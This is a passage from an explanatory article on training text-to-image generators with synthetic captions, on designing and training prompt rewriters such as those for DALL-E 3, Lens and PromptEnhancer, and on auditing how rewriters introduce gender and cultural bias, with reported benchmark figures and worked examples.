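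Short captions with no altered sentences led to an average score of 0.320. Captions with three extra descriptions contained almost three times as many nouns, but led to a score of 0.300 when every sentence was altered. Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall. The best result, 0.347, came from captions that were both detailed and correct.

That conclusion depends on comparing the extremes. Detailed captions with half their sentences altered scored 0.324, slightly more than short, fully correct ones. A captioner that makes some mistakes can therefore still be worth using for long captions, while one that makes a mistake in every sentence should be limited to short ones. Extra detail raised the score by 0.062 when every sentence contained an error, but by only 0.028 when none did, perhaps because even a faulty sentence adds some correct information missing from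 the rest of the caption.

### Which captioner, and what it gets to see

Cheng and colleagues then tested three real captioners. BLIP-2 mentioned about two things per caption and was right 93% of the time, LLaVA mentioned about five and was right 91% of the time, and uform mentioned six or seven and was right 83% of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored highest after training on LLaVA's captions (0.384), followed by BLIP-2's (0.377) and uform's (0.371). The order was the same for the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Cheng and colleagues note that a version of LLaVA checked the captions for accuracy, so the accuracy figures may be biased towards LLaVA's own captions. The generator scores don't depend on that check, but the gaps between them are small for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

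Stronger captioners also helped in the newer experiments. Zeng and colleagues tried five models from the Qwen family, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and found that the choice had a substantial effect on the generator. Brack and colleagues found that the generator followed prompts better when they replaced a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Next captioner with a 34-billion one, and that InternVL2-76B brought a much larger improvement. After training on dense captions from either LLaVA model, the generator followed very short prompts less well than before.

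Size may not be the only reason. The LLaVA models invented more details, such as the colours of a bird, and also had trouble keeping to the requested length. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of caption length, and a developer should check both on a sample before captioning millions of images.

Training programs often crop images to a square, and a caption written for the full picture may mention a dog that the crop has removed. Captioning the cropped version avoids this. In Zeng and colleagues' test, captions of cropped images gave a DPG score of 83.72 and a PRISM score of 50.8, compared with 83.16 and 51.3 for captions of full images. One score rose and the other fell by about the same amount, so the reasons to crop first are speed and common sense. Brack and colleagues likewise found little harm in showing the captioner a smaller copy of the image,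 which also takes less compute.

### What human text carries that a captioner drops

Captioners work from the image, and much of what people write beside an image isn't visible in it. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) recaptioned about 1.3 billion web images in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*. The average caption grew from about 10 to 49 tokens, but the examples they print show specific information being lost. "Western Kingbird" became "a small, gray and yellow bird". The new caption for a photograph labelled with the name of the Eldora Speedway in Ohio described race cars on a dirt track, and the one for a photograph from Siesta Key in Florida described a busy beach with umbrellas.

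Synthetic captions can also leave out an image's purpose. In an example from *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), the original caption is "Blood Donor Cats", and the synthetic one describes a cat with a white nose looking up. The synthetic caption doesn't mention blood donation, so it wouldn't help a vet who wants a poster to recruit donors.

Names do sometimes survive, as in another pair from the same source, where a 1929 Ford Model A keeps its full name. The captioner that Li, Tu and colleagues used could also copy legible names in the image, though it copied "The Trike Brotherhood" from a belt buckle as "The Tike Brotherhood".

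Keeping the alt text preserves names but adds a lot of noise. One image in Brack and colleagues' training set shows a woman in red with a sword. The InternVL2 caption describes her as "a fierce warrior woman". The alt text is a headline about the postponed release of *Mulan* and two other films, so it includes the name missing from the caption but also two film titles unrelated to the image.

Human text is also meant to keep the generator used to ordinary phrasing, but whether it does depends on the kind of human text. Segalis and colleagues compared their training captions with MS-COCO, a set of short descriptions that people wrote for photographs, which they used as a stand-in for prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alt text was 0.45 away from MS-COCO, their long synthetic captions 0.24 and their short ones 0.18. Plain synthetic sentences are therefore closer than alt text to tidy human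 descriptions. But people also type fragments, and alt text such as "siesta key florida picture" looks a lot like something a user would enter.

If a generator has never seen "western kingbird" paired with a picture, a user who types it will probably get a convincing picture of the wrong bird, a mistake that people who don't know birds would miss. The network that encodes the prompt learned from other text and may well place the word near other birds. Similarly, a prompt for Siesta Key would produce a pleasant but generic beach. Rewriting the prompt can repair some of this, since a language model may add that the kingbird is grey and yellow. It helps less with a particular racetrack or a person's face, which are hard to describe precisely. None of these groups scored names separately, so how much a generator loses without them can only be inferred.

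### How much human text to keep

Li, Tu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the mix, though their widest range of results is for CLIP rather than an image generator. They trained CLIP models on eleven mixtures of original and synthetic captions. In one test, the models sorted images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories by comparing each image with the category names. Accuracy was 69.7% after training on original captions alone, 67.2% with an even mix, 58.4% with 10% original captions, and 36.0% with synthetic captions alone.

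The mixtures did best in the other test, where the model had to find the right image for a short description. On MS-COCO, the model trained on an even mix ranked the right image first 42.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for original captions alone and 34.1% for synthetic ones alone.

The loss of names could explain the fall in classification accuracy, because ImageNet's categories include many species and breeds that a captioner would call "a small bird" or "a brown dog". Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that a model trained only on long text handles short labels poorly. Either way, the result doesn't carry over directly to generators. It matters for developers who train a new CLIP model to encode prompts, and less for those who use an existing text encoder.

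Li, Tu and colleagues also trained a small image generator on eight mixtures. They tested it with the short original MS-COCO captions and with their own long versions. GPT-4V, a vision-capable model, also rated the images generated from the long prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Share of original captions | FID, short prompts (lower is better) | FID, long prompts (lower is better) | GPT-4V rating, long prompts |
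|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6 | 27.8 | 2.53 |
| 10% | 36.0 | 27.2 | 2.51 |
| 20% | 35.8 | 28.4 | 2.53 |
| 50% | 35.3 | 30.2 | 2.13 |
| 75% | 31.3 | 32.7 | 1.89 |
| 100% | 32.5 | 36.2 | 1.40 |

The best mix depends on prompt length. With short prompts, the generated images were closest to real photographs when three quarters of the captions were original. With long prompts, using more than 20% original text made the results visibly worse. Between 10% and 20% looks like a reasonable compromise for a product that expands most prompts, because it slightly improves the short-prompt score and barely worsens results on long prompts. At 5%, the share that OpenAI kept for DALL-E 3, the short-prompt FID was 38.5, slightly worse than with no original text. The one-point difference may be noise, but this experiment gives no support for such a small share.

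An image model can be trained without any human text. Zeng and colleagues trained i1 only on synthetic captions, and on five benchmarks it came close to leading models whose developers release the weights but not the data. But they expanded every prompt before testing, so those scores are weak evidence of how the model handles a few words typed by a user.

### Captions can change who appears in the pictures

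Replacing the captions can shift a generator's defaults even if the images stay the same. Brack and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations and used a classifier to estimate how many of the people looked male. All three models they compared drew more men than the original Stable Diffusion. The shift was smaller for the model trained on web captions, which referred to men less often than the synthetic captions did. With dense or random-length captions, the average share of men was close to their share in the training images.

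Only the captions differed between the models, so this is evidence that captions matter. But a developer can't predict the outcome by counting words. Fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions were men, yet about 80% of the generated ones were. Brack and colleagues suspect the data contained too few psychologists for the model to learn from. They also think the images have more influence than the captions, though even that relationship was weak. A developer who changes the captions therefore has to check the generated images again, including those for occupations that are rare in the data.

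### The choices side by side

| Choice | Gain | Cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Long captions only | Strong results on long or expanded prompts (Zeng and colleagues) | Bland, similar images from short prompts (Brack and colleagues); the product depends on its rewriter |
| Mixed caption lengths | Better results on short prompts, with little or no loss on long ones (Brack and colleagues; Segalis and colleagues) | The best proportions are unknown, and "long" ranges from 21 words to a paragraph |
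| Several captions per image | Small gains, larger when images are few and training is long (Zeng and colleagues) | Each caption needs another run of the captioner; Brack and colleagues saw no benefit over a few passes |
| More detail at the risk of errors | Helps even when half the sentences contain a mistake (Cheng and colleagues) | Short, correct captions do better than long ones with a mistake in every sentence |
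| A stronger captioner | Better prompt following in all three comparisons of captioners | Higher computing cost; length control needs checking as well as accuracy |
| Captioning the cropped image | Faster, and the caption can't mention what the crop removed | No clear change in scores (Zeng and colleagues) |
| 10–20% human text | Slightly better images from short prompts (Li, Tu and colleagues); keeps some names and places | Brings in irrelevant text; nobody has measured the benefit for names |
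| Half or more human text | The best FID on short prompts, at 75% (Li, Tu and colleagues) | Clearly worse results on long prompts |

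## Writing and training the prompt rewriter

The simplest rewriter is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction. Betker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for DALL-E 3, and they print the instruction in an appendix. DALL-E 3 was less prepared for short prompts because it was trained on long captions. Other developers train a smaller language model for the job. Either way, developers have to decide how much the rewriter may add to the user's words. They express that decision in rules, in the examples they attach, and in the scores they use for training.

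### The DALL-E 3 instruction

The instruction presents GPT-4 as part of a team of bots, with a partner that draws whatever GPT-4 describes. GPT-4 must turn people's short prompts into "extremely detailed and descriptive" ones of 15 to 80 words. If the user asks for a change, GPT-4 should rework the whole description instead of just making it longer.

For new images, no rule requires GPT-4 to keep what the user asked for, and none exempts prompts that are already detailed. If GPT-4 followed the word limit, a carefully written 100-word prompt would lose at least 20 words.

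The instruction includes examples of good expansions. The table below covers two of them and two other rewrites from the same paper. It separates what the user stated, what GPT-4 decided because the user's words called for a decision, and what GPT-4 added without any such reason.

| Prompt | Kept | Resolved | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a man holding a sword" | The sword; the man, now a "figure" | He stands and raises the sword above his head | Pale skin, long white hair, a dark forest, a blade glowing blue |
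| "draw a frog playing dominoes" | The frog and the game | A table to play on, and an opponent | The opponent is an elderly raccoon; a jacket and jeans for the frog; a green cloth; a forest |
| A pizza the size of a quarter, paid for with a quarter the size of a pizza | Both odd sizes | The quarter is a coin, and a customer hands it over at a counter | An astonished cashier and amazed onlookers |
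| A badly misspelled request for a small vessel with oars, sails or an engine | The vessel and all three ways of moving it | The spelling | A serene lake, warm sunlight, birds |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Dominoes usually takes two players, so adding an opponent is reasonable, but nothing suggests a raccoon. Any picture of a man has to show him with some kind of hair or none, but GPT-4 specified an unusual kind and put him in a dark forest, which turned a plain request into a fantasy scene. A fencing teacher who wanted a picture for a leaflet couldn't use it, even though it contains a man and a sword.

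In the same example, the user next asks for the light to be red. The original prompt didn't mention any light, so the user is reacting to a glow that GPT-4 invented. The new description changes the colour of the light and keeps the white hair and the forest. Keeping them is sensible if the user liked them, but a user who just didn't comment on the hair also gets it again in the next picture.

Expansion is most useful in the pizza example, where the rewrite turns a play on words into a scene with a clear place for each object. In the vessel example, GPT-4 corrected the spelling and added the weather, but it didn't specify oars, sails or an engine. The user's sentence left only that undecided, so the generator still has to choose.

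Betker and colleagues tested expansion on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. DALL-E 3's images passed 70.4% of the time with the original prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones. For DALL-E 2 the rate rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, and for Stable Diffusion XL from 46.9% to 51.1%. The larger gain for DALL-E 3 fits the idea that dense captions had prepared it for long text, though the three generators also differ in other ways. The grader ignored extra objects, so the raccoon would cost nothing. The test therefore shows that requested things came out right more often, and leaves open whether anyone wanted the additions. (The same grader did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those that required counting.)

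### Instructions that limit additions

Later instructions put more limits on the rewriter. The general instruction for *Lens*, from a Microsoft team, bans adding important new objects, which would exclude the raccoon but probably not the jeans. The rewriter should also leave a prompt unchanged if it is already detailed enough, or make only minimal edits for fluency and clarity.

Under the instruction, the rewriter should also work out simple answers that the request directly and clearly implies. If the user wants a blackboard showing the answer to 2+2, the new prompt should say that the board shows "2+2=4". The rewriter must not use words like "maybe" and "or", so if it followed this rule it would have to choose between oars, sails and an engine. That makes the picture easier to draw, but the user may have wanted to see what the generator would produce.

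The examples that accompany these rules are much less restrained. "A woman standing on a street" becomes a 51-word description of a young woman alone just after sunrise, with long dark hair and a beige trench coat over a white dress. "A bathroom" gains a freestanding white bathtub and a small plant, much like the room that OpenAI's captioner described as luxurious. All seven example rewrites end by naming a kind of photography, although none of the users asked for a photograph. The longest example prompt has six words, so no example shows a detailed prompt being left alone. These examples may well influence a language model more than the one line about minimal edits.

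Microsoft's team used GPT-5.5 to write some of this wording. They gave it the current instruction and summaries of failed images, had it write a better instruction, and repeated the process. This requires no training, but the result depends on what the team counts as a failure. If the summaries list missing objects but never unwanted ones, GPT-5.5 gets no evidence that the rewriter should add less.

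The team wrote separate instructions for benchmarks, and those for GenEval are very different from the general ones. The rewriter receives both the prompt and the benchmark's own list of required objects, counts, colours and positions, and has to follow the list if the two disagree. It should place the objects well apart against a simple background, so that an object detector can find them, and add no story or mood. The team therefore asks for plain descriptions when images are scored on getting the requested objects right.

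The team compared several language models as rewriters for the same generator:

| Rewriter | OneIG (mixed tasks) | GenEval (objects and attributes) | LongText (lettering) | CVTG (lettering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.843 | 0.893 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.522 | 0.820 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.542 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.546 | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
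| GPT-5.5 | 0.557 | 0.930 | 0.937 | 0.869 |

Rewriting prompts with the smallest model gave worse results than not rewriting them on three of the four benchmarks. The open model GPT-OSS did about as well as GPT-5.5 except on GenEval. These scores come from the benchmark instructions, so they don't show how well the general instruction that ordinary users would get works.

### Training on simulated prompts

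A small language model is cheaper to run than GPT-5.5, and training can make up some of the difference in ability. In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter for Tencent's generator HunyuanImage 2.1 without changing the generator.

Training the rewriter required a large number of short prompts paired with good expansions. A captioner wrote short descriptions of existing images, which provided 2.26 million simulated prompts without collecting any from users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several expansions for each prompt. Automatic checks for lost information and changes of meaning reduced a million examples to 611,921. The generator then made images from the candidate expansions, and professional annotators picked the expansion whose image best matched the user's intent and looked best. This left 485,119 examples.

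No user wrote these prompts, so the annotators could judge intent only from the words. Each prompt came from a real picture that could have shown what the short description left out, but the published procedure doesn't use the picture after captioning.

Gemini is instructed to begin each expansion with a general overview, then give details organised by position, then the style. The expansion must stay faithful to the subject and attributes in the original prompt. Two of the rules on style contradict each other. One is to assume photography if the prompt doesn't mention a style, and the other is not to assume a photograph unless the prompt specifies one. A user who types "a wedding cake" could get a photograph or something else, depending on which rule Gemini followed in similar training examples.

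Each example also includes a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that the rewriter learns to produce before the new prompt. To write it, Gemini received the short prompt and the finished expansion, and had to explain how one led to the other without revealing what the expansion contained. Practising this reasoning may help the rewriter notice a negation or an unclear pronoun. But the passage is a justification written after the expansion, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a record of why the rewriter added something.

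Training had two stages. First the rewriter learned to imitate the examples. Then Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training favours those with higher scores. For each of about 50,000 new simulated prompts, the rewriter wrote eight versions and the generator drew an image from each. An evaluator gave each image a score rᵢ. The method, called GRPO, compares each score with the others in its group, usually as

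$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{sd}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

Training makes versions with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. A small penalty keeps the rewriter from moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

The evaluator covers 24 points, such as negation, counting, materials, facial expressions and lettering. One sample prompt asks for beef noodles without scallions. Wang and colleagues trained the evaluator on images paired with long rewritten prompts, but during reinforcement learning it compares each image with the short original prompt.

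Suppose all eight versions of "a man holding a sword" produce an image of a man with a sword. If the evaluator gives them all the same score, no version gains an advantage, and training doesn't discourage adding white hair or a forest. The rewriter keeps embellishing prompts as it learned to from Gemini. If mentioning a forest helped the generator draw the sword correctly, training would even encourage the addition.

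The rewriter improved accuracy on 20 of the 24 points. It gained 17.3 percentage points on similarity (a lake shaped like a guitar, for example), 15.0 on counting and 13.9 on resolving pronouns. Accuracy didn't change on two points and fell by less than one percentage point on text layout and on interactions without contact. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes makes simple requests ambiguous or too specific. They report an average gain of 5.1 percentage points, but the gains they list imply a simple average of at least 5.4, so the published figure may be weighted.

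The test prompts were written around the same 24 points that the evaluator rewards, which favours this rewriter. The English prompts also average about 500 characters, far longer than a typical short prompt. The results are therefore better evidence that rewriting helps a generator follow complicated requests than that it fills in short ones well.

### Checking the rewrite against a draft image

A rewriter that works only with text can describe things that make no sense as pictures. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, give the example of a glass of water turned upside down, which a rewriter expanded into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air. Their method, FaithRewriter, uses draft images to find such mistakes while preparing the training data:

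1. A language model expands the original prompt T₀ into a first rewrite, T₁.
2. The generator draws T₁. (The paper's abstract describes this draft as coming from the original prompt, but the method section uses the rewrite.)
3. A vision-capable language model looks for a clear conflict between the draft and T₀, such as a wrong count or an object in the wrong place. If it finds one, it identifies the wording responsible and writes a corrected version, T₂. If it finds none, the team discards the example.
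4. The generator draws T₂, and a judge checks that the mistake is gone, that everything in the original prompt is still there, and that no new mistake has appeared.

The first inspection found clear failures in 55–65% of the candidates, and 35–45% of all candidates passed the final check. Liu and colleagues used the survivors to train a small text-only rewriter. It first learned to produce T₂ from T₀, and then learned to prefer T₂ to T₁ through a method called direct preference optimisation. In its standard form, this method minimises

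$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(T_2 \mid T_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T_2 \mid T_0)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(T_1 \mid T_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T_1 \mid T_0)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the rewriter gives to a text, π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls when the rewriter raises the probability of the corrected text relative to the faulty one.

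Liu and colleagues contrast T₂ with T₁ and not with the original prompt because T₂ is nearly always longer than the original, so the rewriter might have learned only that longer is better. T₁ and T₂ are similar in length and style, which leaves the mistake as the main difference. After training, the rewriter needs no draft images, so it runs as fast as any other text-only model of its size.

The test of FaithRewriter used detailed prompts written by a language model, each with ten questions about what the image should show. Qwen-Image generated the images, and Gemini answered the questions by looking at them. The original prompts scored 62.1. A Qwen3-8B rewriter trained on ordinary text-only rewrites raised the score to 68.8, and FaithRewriter, trained from the same base model, raised it to 74.8. In a separate comparison using another base model, having the language model criticise its own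 text made almost no difference (66.4 to 66.5). Revising with the draft image raised the score to 68.1, the final check to 69.6 and the preference stage to 70.8.

The qualitative examples explain some of the gain. For a prompt describing an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", the text-only rewrite produced an image with an actual coffee table in it, the familiar fault of drawing whatever the text mentions. FaithRewriter's version produced an aquarium of the right size and no table.

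Some of Liu and colleagues' results contradict their claim that every rewriting method did better than the raw prompt. An untrained Llama 3.1 rewriter scored lower than the raw prompts with all three judges. The judges also rated how well each image matched its text overall, and on this rating the rewriters trained on text-only rewrites did worse than the raw prompts in all nine combinations of rewriter and judge, even though they did better on the detailed questions in eight of the nine. The paper doesn't explain this conflict. The rewrites may have gotten more of the requested details right while adding things that made the whole picture a poorer match.

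### What the scores count as intent

Both teams claim their training methods bring images closer to the user's intent, but they measure something narrower. Wang and colleagues take intent to be the text of a machine-written caption, checked on 24 points, while Liu and colleagues take it to be a vision-capable model's interpretation of a prompt that another model made up. Sixty-two people ranked FaithRewriter's images as the most faithful to the prompts, but the prompts weren't their own.

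This is a reasonable way to catch missing or misplaced objects, but it can't help the baker who typed "a wedding cake" and had a dark chocolate one in mind. A tall white cake would pass either method's check because the prompt doesn't mention chocolate. Neither method would penalize the white icing, even though she didn't ask for it.

Neither method teaches a rewriter when to leave a prompt unchanged. In their first stage, Wang and colleagues train the rewriter to imitate expanded prompts. Liu and colleagues discard cases where the first rewrite caused no clear problem, and in the cases they keep, the preferred answer is always another rewrite, never the user's own prompt. To teach the rewriter restraint, a developer would have to add examples in which the best output is the original prompt, and neither paper describes doing so.

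### "Can only help and never hurt"

*Boogu-Image-0.1*, which presents an open image generator, describes a good rewriter as a translator that changes a prompt only when the user's intent is unclear, unlike an enhancer, which embellishes every prompt. Clear and complete prompts should pass through essentially unchanged. According to the paper, rewriting under this principle "can only help and never hurt".

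The claim would hold for a rewriter that knew what the user wanted, because it could compare every possible rewrite with the original and keep the original whenever nothing beat it. A real rewriter has to guess, and it can mistake a clear prompt for an unclear one or misread a prompt that is unclear. Suppose the baker wants a chocolate cake, and the generator draws one in 5% of images when given "a wedding cake". She has about a 40% chance of seeing one among ten pictures. If the rewriter specifies white icing, her chance drops to almost zero, so the rewrite hurts her even though her prompt was incomplete.

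Even a rewrite that leaves the prompt "essentially unchanged" may alter the image. In an example from the same paper, two prompts ask for a dragon and a phoenix in paper-cut style. The original Chinese prompts differ only by one character meaning "and", but the images are markedly different. The *Lens* instruction permits minimal edits of this kind, so a rewriter could add the word for the sake of grammar.

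The Boogu team offers three kinds of evidence for its rewriter. The first is a poster, for which the rewriter expanded the prompt "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a plan with three sections, a navy chalkboard background, labelled arrows and drawings of a book, a shopping cart and a rocket. The resulting image is much better organised than the one from the original prompt. The rewrite is also a clear case of enhancement, since nothing in the request suggests a chalkboard or a shopping cart.

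The second is a set of pairwise comparisons, summarised as

$$S = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

A score above 1 means the rewriter won more often than it lost. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, S would be 70/60, or about 1.17, and the rewriter would still have made the image worse in 30 cases out of 100. Larger reasoning models generally scored higher, though one with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion. For unsafe requests the score was below 1, which the team expected because the rewriter deliberately changes those requests.

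The third comes from a benchmark that rates five qualities of an image. The team tested two versions of its generator with and without the reasoning rewriter, in Chinese and English. Scores rose with the rewriter in 19 of the 20 comparisons and fell by 0.35 points in the other. The largest gains, of more than 8 points, were in creativity. These results are good on average, but the rise in creativity suggests that the rewriter does more than translate the user's prompt.

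None of this tests the "never hurt" claim. Testing it would require running the rewriter on clear, complete prompts, counting how many it changed, and comparing the resulting images with those from the original wording. The Boogu team reports no such test, so "never hurt" remains a design goal.

### What a builder has to decide

**When to leave a prompt alone.** If a prompt needs no changes, a program can skip the rewriter, which is safer than asking a language model to copy the text exactly. It is harder to decide which prompts need no changes. Length is a poor guide, because "a white circle on a black background" is short but nearly complete, while a long description of a room may not mention who is in it. The effect of skipping the rewriter also depends on the generator. The long-caption model trained by Zeng and colleagues did very badly on GenEval without prompt expansion. Lens also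 learned from long captions alone, yet it reached 0.843 without a rewriter. It had a much larger training set, a stronger text encoder and further reinforcement learning, any of which might explain the difference. A builder should test the generator in question before assuming that every short prompt needs rewriting.

The safest details for the rewriter to add are those the request depends on, such as a table for the dominoes or the answer to the sum on the blackboard. Details of light and viewpoint are riskier because they can change the picture's mood, and new characters are riskier still. The examples should follow the rules for additions, and some should show a prompt returned unchanged. Testing has to cover additions as well as omissions, since the graders described above would all accept the added raccoon.

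**How closely to match the training captions.** The Boogu team argues that each generator needs its own rewriter, because text in the style of one model's captions may be unfamiliar to another. The evidence is mixed. The same FaithRewriter prompts raised the scores of three generators by about 12 or 13 points each. Qwen-Image also scored higher on all four benchmarks with the instructions written for Lens than in its listed results without a rewriter. But when Liu and colleagues used the PromptEnhancer rewriter with Qwen-Image, two of the three judges rated the images lower overall than those from the raw prompts. That rewriter had learned from a different generator's images, though this may not explain the lower ratings.

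Rewritten prompts may not need to match the training captions exactly. The training captions for Lens average 109 words in full sentences, whereas the example rewrites in its general instruction run from about 30 to 65 words and often end in fragments such as "shallow depth of field". The experiment with repeated prompts also showed that not all of the benefit comes from new content. A builder could therefore try a rewriter that restates the user's request at greater length, spelling out each object and its position, before letting it add new content.

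## Finding out whose assumptions fill the gaps

When someone types "a nurse", the picture has to show a person of some gender, age and ethnicity in some kind of workplace. If the nurse is a young blonde woman, nothing in the picture explains why. Most of the nurses in the training images may have been women, the rewriter may have added "a young woman with blonde hair", or the company may have a rule about how to show people. Anyone who wants to change the result needs to know which it was. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, point out that correcting the generator may not help much if the rewriter has already put a stereotype into the prompt, because a good generator draws what the prompt describes.

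### Who may have made the choice

The table lists the possible sources of an unstated detail, roughly in the order they affect the picture. The reward model is the program that scores outputs during reinforcement learning.

| Possible source | Evidence that would reveal its influence |
|---|---|
| Authors of web text | The detail often accompanies the word in the original captions, and a generator trained on the same images with other captions draws it less often |
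| Writers of the captioner's fine-tuning examples | The detail appears in their examples, and a captioner trained on different examples mentions it less |
| The captioner | It reports the detail in images where people don't see it, or mentions it for some groups and not others |
| Author of the rewriter's instruction | The same language model adds the detail less often after someone deletes or changes a line |
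| The rewriter's own training | Other language models add different details when given the same instruction |
| The reward model | It gives an image with the detail a higher score than a matching image without it, and the rewriter adds the detail more often after reinforcement learning |
| Company policy | The company publishes a rule or announces a change, and the rewrites change at about the same time |

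Usually only the developer can test the influence of training captions, because it requires retraining the model. Brack and colleagues retrained an open generator on new captions and found that this changed how often it drew men. OpenAI hasn't published the fine-tuning captions behind DALL-E 3, so nobody outside the company can check how those captions described nurses.

An instruction is easier to test if the generator is open. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* deleted the instructions built into two generators, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. It then measured how skewed the people in the images were by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, on a scale from 0 (all categories equally common) to 1 (the greatest possible skew). Without the instruction, the average score fell only from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA. These figures suggest that most of the skew had another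 source, although the paper stresses the instructions' role in the bias.

In the same study, adding a fixed request for fairness made the skew slightly worse on plain occupation prompts (0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image). The score fell to 0.804 when the language model instead looked for likely stereotypes in each prompt and wrote a new instruction for that prompt. Whoever writes an instruction therefore has some influence, but can't assume that the wording will have the intended effect.

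Language models also differ in how they rewrite prompts. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral as rewriters meant to reduce bias. ChatGPT made half of the couples same-sex, while Claude mainly varied ethnicity and age. Mistral varied the gender and ethnicity of a group of dancers but not their age, and none of its dancers had a disability. Since all four models were used for the same purpose, the differences probably come from their training.

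Without a request for diversity, a rewriter's habits may lean towards the West. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' answers to survey questions fitted a single Western-skewed profile until the prompt named a country. This is only indirect evidence about rewriters, because they describe pictures rather than answer surveys.

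For reward models, the best available evidence comes from programs that score how well an image matches its prompt. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. CLIP, the similar model ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini then scored the pictures. The prompts didn't mention traditional clothing, yet all three programs gave higher average scores to pictures that showed it. GPT-4.1 mini's averages were 80.0 with traditional clothing and 74.4 without, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. When Alsudais removed the country from the text used for scoring, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional clothing.

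A developer who used such a score as a reward could therefore unintentionally train a rewriter to add traditional dress. But the pictures differed in more than clothing, and Alsudais didn't test whether any company had trained a rewriter this way.

Refusals can also hint at company policy. When Urman and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 prompts about politics, it refused 72% of the Chinese-language prompts about China, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. The difference might come from a deliberate rule or from a safety filter that learned to associate some countries with danger.

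### How to audit one prompt

The two halves of the formula from the start, r for the rewriter and g for the generator, call for separate measurements. An audit of "a nurse" could go like this:

1. Before looking at any results, decide which details to record and what distribution would count as balanced.
2. Collect a few hundred rewrites of the same prompt, noting the date, the model version and any refusals. A refused prompt returns no rewrite, so leaving refusals out of the record would hide part of the system's behaviour.
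3. Have two people independently record what each rewrite adds, such as gender, ethnicity, age, setting and mood. "Not specified" has to be one of the options.
4. Generate one image from each rewrite and an equal number from the verbatim prompt, using the same generator and settings. Mix the images so that the people recording the details don't know which prompt each came from.
5. Compare the two sets of images, and report the margin of error.

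An article in UX Magazine shows that the second and third steps don't need special access. Its author asked ChatGPT for images of "a man", "a woman" and "a person" in six languages, 20 times each, found the rewritten prompts in the image filenames, and recorded the age, ethnicity, gender and art style in each one. To check how far two people agree, an auditor can follow *DebiasPI* (2025), in which pairs of annotators coded the first 40 images and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Annotators then re-examined the images on which agreement was weaker.

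The fourth step is harder with a commercial product that always rewrites prompts. An auditor can give both texts to an open generator instead, but the rewriting may affect that generator's images differently from the product's.

#### The nurse example, with invented numbers

Suppose the rewriter specifies a woman in 50% of rewrites, a man in 30%, and neither in 20%. The generator draws the specified gender 98% of the time and the other gender 2% of the time. When the text leaves gender open, it draws a woman 90% of the time. The share of women is then

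$$0.50 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.676$$

Users therefore see a woman in 67.6% of images, compared with 90% if the generator receives the verbatim prompt.

An audit of the rewritten prompts alone can't show which way the images will shift, because the shift also depends on how often the generator draws women when a prompt doesn't specify gender. This rewriter specifies women more often than men, yet it makes women less common in the images. With a different generator that draws women half the time when gender is unspecified, the same rewriter would raise their share to 59.6%.

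The calculation assumes that nothing else in the rewrite affects gender, which may not be true. A rewrite that mentions a "gentle, caring smile" might make the generator more likely to draw a woman even if it never uses the word "woman". To check, the auditor can delete the gendered words from the rewrites, generate a third set of images, and see whether the share of women is still near 90%.

The comparison also needs enough images. The 22-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points with 100 images in each set, but about 34 points with ten, which is too wide to show that the rewriter had any effect. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used ten images per occupation for each model. That was enough to find that nurses skewed heavily female under gender-neutral prompts, but it would be too few for this comparison.

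An auditor should also try several wordings. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew men in 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation, but in 65.7% when it described the work instead. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the share of men varied more across five wordings in the newest Stable Diffusion model tested than in the oldest. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the mix of people can also change with the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the text steers the image.

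### What rewriters add about culture and place

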